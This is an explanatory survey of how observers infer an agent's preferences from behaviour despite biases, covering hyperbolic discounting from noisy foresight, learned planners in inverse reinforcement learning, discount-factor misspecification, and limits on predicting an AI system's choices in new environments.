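In the econometric models, an agent that gives less weight to the future really cares less about it. *Myopia and Discounting*, by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, describes an agent that cares about the future as much as the present but can't see it clearly. The agent estimates a future reward by imagining it. This estimate is right on average but noisy, so the agent combines it with what it knows about rewards of that kind.

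Suppose such rewards average 0 with a variance of v, and the noise in the agent's imagination has a variance of w for each day of delay. By Bayes' rule, the agent should give an imagined reward t days away a weight of

$$\frac{v}{v+wt}=\frac{1}{1+kt},\qquad k=\frac{w}{v}$$

This is the hyperbolic discount function again. The agent's average estimate of a distant reward is lower because the agent allows for errors in imagining it.

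Like a hyperbolic discounter, the agent therefore tends to prefer a larger, later reward over a smaller, earlier one when both are far off, but to switch once the earlier one is near.

A sophisticated discounter who foresaw this reversal would pay to lock in the larger reward. Gabaix and Laibson's agent wouldn't, because it expects its later estimates to be more accurate than its present ones. A helper should therefore give this agent better information about the future and leave its options open, whereas a person with a self-control problem might benefit from fewer options.

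People with noisy foresight and naive discounters both see no need for commitment, so refusing to commit doesn't prove that someone has noisy foresight. But Gabaix and Laibson also predict that people with noisy foresight will seem more patient when they have relevant experience or more time to think, and less patient when they are distracted. There would be no reason to expect these changes if the discount function were part of the person's preferences.

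### Learning the bias from data

An observer who doesn't want to choose a list of biases could try to learn the whole planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Because of the impossibility result, they needed some assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

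The method's planner is a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. If the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, the method first trains the network to reproduce the agent's behaviour in those tasks. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the estimated rewards in the other tasks until the network's output matches the agent's behaviour there. If the observer knows no rewards, the method first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together.

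The researchers used 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of agent, including naive, sophisticated, myopic and overconfident ones, and a noisier version of each. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would earn if it used the inferred rewards.

| Agent | Network trained to be optimal | Network trained on softmax choice | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
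|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Naive, with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Myopic | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But an ordinary, exact planning algorithm that assumed near-perfect planning (last column) beat every network on all six agents without added noise, even though five of those agents were biased. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. That is true of those six agents, but the exact algorithm did very badly on some of the noisy ones.

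When the researchers left out the step in which the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, the inferred rewards were almost useless. Planning with them earned 2.6% of the maximum, whichever agent the method had observed. Yet the method predicted behaviour better without that step. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% with the step included. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and it means that accurate predictions are poor evidence that an observer has found the right preferences.

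The assumption that people plan in the same way in similar tasks may also be too strong. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who thinks many moves ahead in chess may still put off a tax return until the last day.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect planning

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer who knows an agent's bias can sometimes learn more about the rewards from that agent than from a perfect planner. They changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time, such as the discount factor or the transition probabilities, and measured how much an observer with the correct model could learn.

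In one test, a simulated driver wants to merge between two cars, and the observer considers four possible reward functions. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in roughly the same way under all four, so watching them reveals almost nothing about which one they have. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and merges otherwise. For this driver, the observer's average score was equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of 50% every time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

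Noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfect planner's choice between two options shows which is better but not by how much. A softmax agent makes fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, so an observer who sees enough of its choices can work out how large the difference is.

Chan and colleagues compared eight kinds of biased agent with a perfect planner in small random problems. Seven of the eight had at least one setting in which the agent's behavior revealed more about its preferences than the perfect planner's did. But many other settings revealed less, and the advantage depends on knowing the agent's bias.

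An observer who wrongly treats a biased agent as a softmax agent can end up with less accurate beliefs than they had before watching it. In one example, an agent that looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward because it can't see a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes softmax choice concludes that the small reward is nearly as valuable as the large one. Across the random problems, this assumption often made the observer's beliefs less accurate.

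This sounds worse than the results from Shah and colleagues, where assuming softmax choice still earned 80% of the maximum on average, but the two studies measured different things. Chan and colleagues penalized observers for being confident in the wrong reward function. Shah and colleagues checked whether the inferred rewards led to good plans, which often requires only finding the best square. Chan and colleagues also kept the amount of noise fixed in their comparison. An observer who could estimate it might have attributed more of the behaviour to noise and been less confident.

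The observer may not need to know the bias exactly. In many of the tests, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed softmax choice. An observer who mistook a fixed planning horizon for heavy discounting also did better. All these agents were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that a test with people would be difficult because researchers would need to know a person's true preferences to check the inferred ones, and they could learn the true ones only by making assumptions about the same biases.

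### Small errors in the assumed planner

An observer may assume the right kind of planner but get some of its details slightly wrong. A wrong noise parameter is harmless for many purposes because it only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor. A wrong discount factor is more serious. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that inferences are unreliable for all three standard planners (perfect planning and two versions of softmax choice) if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities.

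Some rewards cancel out. Suppose a traveller passes through a town in one step, and an observer considers a reward function that adds 990 for entering the town and subtracts 1,000 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later penalty is worth −990 on arrival, so the total is zero and doesn't affect the traveller's plans. An observer who assumes this discount factor therefore can't tell from behaviour whether the two amounts belong in the reward function.

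If the traveller's true discount factor is 0.98, the later penalty is worth only −980, and each visit has a net value of 10. If everything else the traveller wants is worth about 1, the observer may infer a reward function that makes visiting the town the main goal, although the traveller has no interest in it. Multiplying both amounts by a hundred would make the visit worth 1,000. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards.

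These are worst cases, and few observers would take such an odd pair of rewards seriously. An observer who considers only small or simple rewards is much safer, which may be why a slightly wrong bias parameter did little harm in many of Chan and colleagues' tests. That safety comes from the observer's assumptions about rewards, so those assumptions need as much justification as the planner does.

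The ambiguity about cancelling rewards also matters less for some purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, if the discount factor is right and the environment stays the same, every reward function that fits a softmax agent gives the same difference in value between any two policies. An observer who only wants to know which of two policies is better for the agent can therefore use any of these reward functions. The choice matters when the observer wants to predict behaviour in a changed environment.

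### When preferences are known but beliefs are not

Predicting an agent's behaviour in a new environment can be impossible even if the observer knows what the agent wants and that it has no bias. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI system that chooses the best action according to its own model of the world. The paper assumes this model correctly predicts the results of every action in the environment where the observer has watched the system.

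In one example, a system chooses between two treatments. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, two with good blood pressure and three without. Of the two types with good blood pressure, treatment A helps one and treatment B helps both. The system will now treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

Nothing changes for the two types that already had good blood pressure, and among them B helps one more type than A. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. The system's model could imply that B would help all three and A none of them, or the reverse. B's advantage, averaged over all patients, could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. Both extremes are consistent with everything the system has done, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

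Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out an action. To rule out A in a case like this one, B's advantage among patients who already have good blood pressure must outweigh the largest possible advantage of A among everyone else. If B's advantage is 50 points, more than two thirds of the patients must already have good blood pressure. The more a new environment resembles situations that were common in the old one, the more an observer can predict.

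### Data that break ties

Watching the agent in varied environments helps distinguish a short planning horizon from a strong preference. In the chocolate problem, an agent that chooses chocolate with a hundred trials left either values it at more than 19.5 or isn't looking far ahead. The observer can then offer the agent a single choice between chocolate and something worth 12. Looking ahead makes no difference to a single choice, so if the agent turns down the chocolate, it probably values chocolate at less than 12 and its planning horizon must be short. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing a perfect planner in enough environments reveals its rewards, apart from their scale and an added constant. But varied environments can't rule out the opposite planner with the opposite rewards, since that pair predicts the same behavior in every environment.

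Tasks with known rewards can rule out the possibility that someone is planning to do badly. If an observer knows that a chess player wants to win, the player's moves show how well they plan, and a planner that always tried to lose wouldn't fit those moves. To infer the player's preferences in other tasks, the observer has to assume that the player's biases are the same there. The observer also has to know the reward in the original task, which behaviour can't establish.

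Demand for commitment distinguishes people who foresee a self-control problem from people whose view of the future is only noisy. According to *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, somebody who could simply follow yesterday's plan would never pay a trainer to force them out of bed. The paper's model doesn't use hyperbolic discounting. Instead, a deliberate system favours kale, an automatic system favours a doughnut, and overriding the automatic system takes effort. With the paper's numbers, a person for whom this effort is moderately high eats a doughnut today but orders kale for tomorrow. Paying to have the doughnut removed is therefore good evidence of a conflict, but it doesn't show which theory of the conflict is right.

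*Stated preferences* can reveal the direction of a mistake. The student who missed the paper deadline may have underestimated the work or overestimated it, and the simplest way to find out is to ask when they had meant to finish. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. A person may also sincerely report an intention they will never act on, as naive discounters do.

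Response times help distinguish preference from noise. If someone picks one option 60% of the time, they may prefer it slightly, or they may have no preference and make errors that favor it. People usually decide faster when the options differ more in value. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in *Time Will Tell* (2021) that an observer who assumes this can sometimes tell which option a person prefers without knowing how the noise is distributed.

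*Gaze* is evidence of what is in the agent's model. A driver who crosses a patch of ice without looking at it probably left it out of the plan, while one who looked at it may have decided that the risk was worth taking. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, gaze could distinguish between opposite preferences. Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may be calling because she wants his money and is relying on her cards, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and is relying on his confidence. If she studied her cards and never glanced at Bob, the first explanation is more likely, provided that she based her decision on what she was looking at.
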